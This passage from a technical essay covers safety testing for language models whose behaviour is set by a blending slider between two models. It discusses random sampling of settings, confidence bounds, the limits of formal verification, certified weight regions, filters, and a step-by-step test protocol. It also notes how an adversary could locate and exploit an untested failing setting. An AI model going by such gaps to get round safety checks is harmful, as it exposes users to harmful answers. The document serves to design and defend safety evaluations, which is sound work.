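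Weiser chose to do 3,000 random runs to show that the probability of a failure is below 0.001. The runs also showed how often the aircraft would exceed its limits in a severe gust. The remedy for the excessive load was to restrict the aircraft to weaker gusts, because adjusting the controller seemed unlikely to help. Bates and colleagues also describe flight restrictions as the normal response when clearance fails.

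The same sequence would work for a language model, with some changes. A count of harmful answers is a poor guide for a search because it stays flat and then jumps. Varga asks for a smooth measure of the distance to the limit, and the average log-probability of refusing could serve as one. The tester can use a surrogate fitted to earlier tests to help choose where to look. Noise will exaggerate the worst result of a long search, so the tester should retest that setting with new prompts before reporting its rate of harmful answers.

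### Drawing settings at random

Random sampling needs no assumption about the shape of the curve. If a share v of settings fails, the chance that N randomly drawn settings all pass is (1 − v)^N. So if 299 random settings all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of settings fail. The number of tests needed is the same for a two-model slider and an eight-model blend, whereas a test grid grows rapidly as models are added.

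Using random cases to design a system as well as to test it is called the scenario approach in engineering. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) defines the risk of a design as the probability that it violates a newly drawn requirement. In one illustration, a design satisfies all five sampled requirements and still violates 20% of the possible ones. The figure of 299 applies only to a model that the developer finished before drawing the settings. A developer who used those settings to choose or adjust the model needs to draw new ones to test it.

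*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a solution that holds for enough samples as "statistically likely to be robust to the entire uncertainty set". That claim is too strong if it means no setting fails. A failing stretch 0.005 wide on a slider from 0 to 1 makes up 0.5% of the settings, and 299 uniform draws have a 22% chance of missing it. Anyone looking for harmful answers could find that stretch and keep the slider there. The sampled settings also have to resemble those people use. If most people leave the slider at its default, uniform sampling is a poor measure of the harm they will encounter.

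Testers can only estimate a language model's harm rate at each sampled setting, so some bad settings will pass by luck. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) handles a similar uncertainty by replacing the unknown true requirements with stricter ones. Here the tester can run 299 fresh prompts at each setting and allow no failures, which catches a setting with a harm rate of 1% at least 95% of the time. Allowing for the bad settings that this test misses raises the number of settings to sample from 299 to 314.

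That adds up to 93,886 answers without a failure, and a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce about 94 failures. Allowing each setting up to eight failures in 1,500 prompts still catches bad settings at least 95% of the time. The 0.1% model would then almost certainly pass at every setting, but the test would need 471,000 answers. A developer who cares only about average harm across all use can draw a new setting for each prompt, and 299 answers in total, all without failure, are then enough for a 1% limit.

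### Proving that harm has no peak in the middle

If harm only rises or only falls as λ increases, testing the two ends of the slider is enough. But a steady rise across the tested settings, as with Ma and colleagues' uncensored skill, doesn't prove that harm also rises steadily between them.

When the preference is an input to the network, software can try to prove monotonicity. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking it is co-NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. This means a counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known method can quickly rule one out in every case. Designers can also build monotonicity in, for example by allowing only non-negative weights on every path from the preference to the output. That suits a small network that outputs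 one risk score. A chat model's harm rate depends on whole answers and on a judge outside the network, so neither approach applies to it directly.

### Verifying a range of weights

Formal verification proves that a network meets an exact specification for every input in a region. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe what current tools can attempt. Each tool had a limited time to prove that a network met a specification or to produce a counterexample. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The benchmarks included small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

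A 7-billion-parameter chat model is about 50 times the size of VGG-16, and nobody has an exact specification of a harmful answer. A typical competition problem is to determine whether any small change to one image can change its label, which is much narrower than determining whether a model is safe. Ladner and colleagues also note that many proof methods implicitly assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. The outcome in cases very close to a limit can therefore depend on the software that runs the network.

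These tools treat the weights as fixed, but a blend changes them. Wurm proves that verifying a ReLU network for every set of weights in a given range belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than verifying one with fixed weights, even if the range for each weight is very narrow. When the weights can vary, each unit multiplies two unknowns instead of an unknown and a known number, and these products build up from layer to layer. Verifiers' current methods for linear constraints can't handle these products directly.

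Wurm's theorem is about weights that vary separately, so it doesn't show that the problem is equally hard for a slider, which moves all the weights together along one line. Wurm also leaves open the case of a single uncertain weight. For one fixed input and a small network, finding the settings at which the output crosses a limit means solving polynomial equations, much like finding where the blended controller became unstable.

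The simplest method that scales computes the range of values each quantity in the network can take, layer by layer. Suppose an output contains the product uv, where u = 1 − λ, v = λ, and the slider λ runs from 0 to 1. The true maximum is 0.25, at the midpoint, but the method gives an upper bound of 1 because it uses the ranges of u and v separately and ignores that they can't both be large. Splitting the slider's range into ten equal parts and treating each one separately lowers the bound to 0.30, and 100 parts lower it to 0.255. In a deep network, the overestimate multiplies at every layer.

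Weights that change sign also make verification harder. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extends CROWN, a standard verification method, to weights known only to within a range. CROWN works backwards from the output, and its calculation depends on whether raising a unit's value raises or lowers the result. If a weight could be positive or negative, both are possible, and the bound has to allow for both. In a blend, this happens with every weight that has opposite signs in the two parent models.

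### Certified regions around a model

A developer can calculate a region of weights in which every model is safe, instead of checking a given blend. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for the largest such region around a trained model. Finding it exactly is intractable, so they restrict the search to simple shapes such as boxes, which give each weight its own permitted range. They then force any later update back inside the box. They define safety by an average score, such as accuracy on an earlier task, and correct for measuring it on a limited sample. They tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate-speech classification and adaptation to several languages.

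A box is convex, so if both parents of a blend lie inside one certified box, every blend between them does too. Such a box is the neural-network counterpart of the shared energy function in control. If only one parent is inside, the certificate covers blends only until the first weight reaches its limit. Suppose a weight may move by 0.005 and differs by 0.02 between the two models. The certificate then ends at λ = 0.25, even if every other weight could move further.

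*SafeAdapt* (2026) uses the same idea in reinforcement learning. It certifies a region of weights around a safe policy and clips each weight back into its permitted range after every update. The guarantee covers only the task for which the developer computed the region, so a new task needs its own safety requirement. These certificates apply to every model in the region, unlike the noise-averaged guarantee for Qwen. Nobody has yet computed a useful certificate for the distance between a large base model and its chat version.

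### Removing the untested settings

The easiest way to handle untested settings is not to offer them. A product can replace a continuous slider with 11 fixed positions and test them all. The software must then reject every other value, including values such as 1.5 sent through a programming interface. Users lose some fine control, though probably few could tell λ = 0.62 from λ = 0.6. Restricting the settings doesn't work for models whose weights people can download.

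A product can also keep a continuous control and use it to choose between whole tested models. The random choice described earlier keeps average harm at or below the worse model's rate, provided the software draws once per task. Alternatively, the software can always use the tested model closest to the requested setting. Cheng and Ugrinovskii compared switching with interpolation on their ring of masses and springs. The tracking cost in that example was about 1% higher when the system switched between controllers (40.29) than when it interpolated (39.80). For language models, the drawbacks are mainly the extra storage and memory needed, plus a visible jump in behaviour when the chosen model changes.

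A safeguard outside the adjustable model, such as an output filter, can cover every setting at once. If the filter blocks at least 95% of harmful answers at every setting, and the model never gives harmful answers more than 20% of the time before filtering, then users see harmful answers at most 1% of the time. Although the filter's weights don't change with λ, the text it receives does. A model steered hard in one direction may phrase harmful answers in ways the filter's developers never tested, so the 95% block rate also needs to be checked across the range of settings.

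Permissions are more dependable where they apply. If the operating system gives an agent no right to delete files outside its working folder, the agent can't delete them at any setting, and nobody needs to examine its weights to know this. Most requirements for a chat model can't be enforced this way. An operating system can't recognise bad medical advice, for example.

### A protocol for one slider

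These steps follow Weiser's order of a grid, then a search, then random draws. The figures are for a slider between two models and a pass mark of 1%.

1. Before testing, write down the range, the blending rule, the prompts, the judge and the pass mark. Fix the setting for the whole of each conversation, or include changes of setting in the tests. Every later claim applies only to this combination.

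2. Decide whether users really need a continuous slider. If 11 positions are enough, run 1,500 prompts at each and block everything in between. With no more than five failures at any position, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that every available setting has a harm rate below 1% on prompts of this kind, and can skip to step 7.

3. If the slider has to be continuous, test a grid that includes both ends, and add settings wherever neighbouring results differ by more than sampling error. This supports claims about the tested settings. It also gives a minimum for L, which is useful mainly for showing that a proposed value is too low.

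4. Search for the worst setting, designing new attacks for each setting instead of reusing old ones, and repeat the worst few with new prompts. A confirmed failure means that the developer has to narrow the range or change the models. If nothing fails, the developer can report the worst rate found and the effort spent looking, but can't call it the worst rate in the range.

5. Draw 314 settings at random, in proportion to expected use, and run 1,500 new prompts at each. If no setting has more than eight failures, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that less than 1% of use will be at settings that exceed the limit. Making this claim alongside another at 95% leaves up to a 10% chance that at least one is wrong. Testing 387 settings instead of 314 halves this claim's share of that risk.

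6. To claim that every setting passes, state L and where it came from. With a proved L and a fine enough grid, the claim has the stated confidence for the whole range. With an estimated L it is conditional, for example "below 1% everywhere, provided the rate never changes faster than 10 points per unit of λ".

7. Add permissions and filters that stay the same at every setting, and record which settings people use. Repeat the tests whenever either parent model, the blending rule or the system prompt changes. If use moves towards settings that were rare in step 5, draw a new sample, because the old claim was weighted by a pattern of use that no longer holds.
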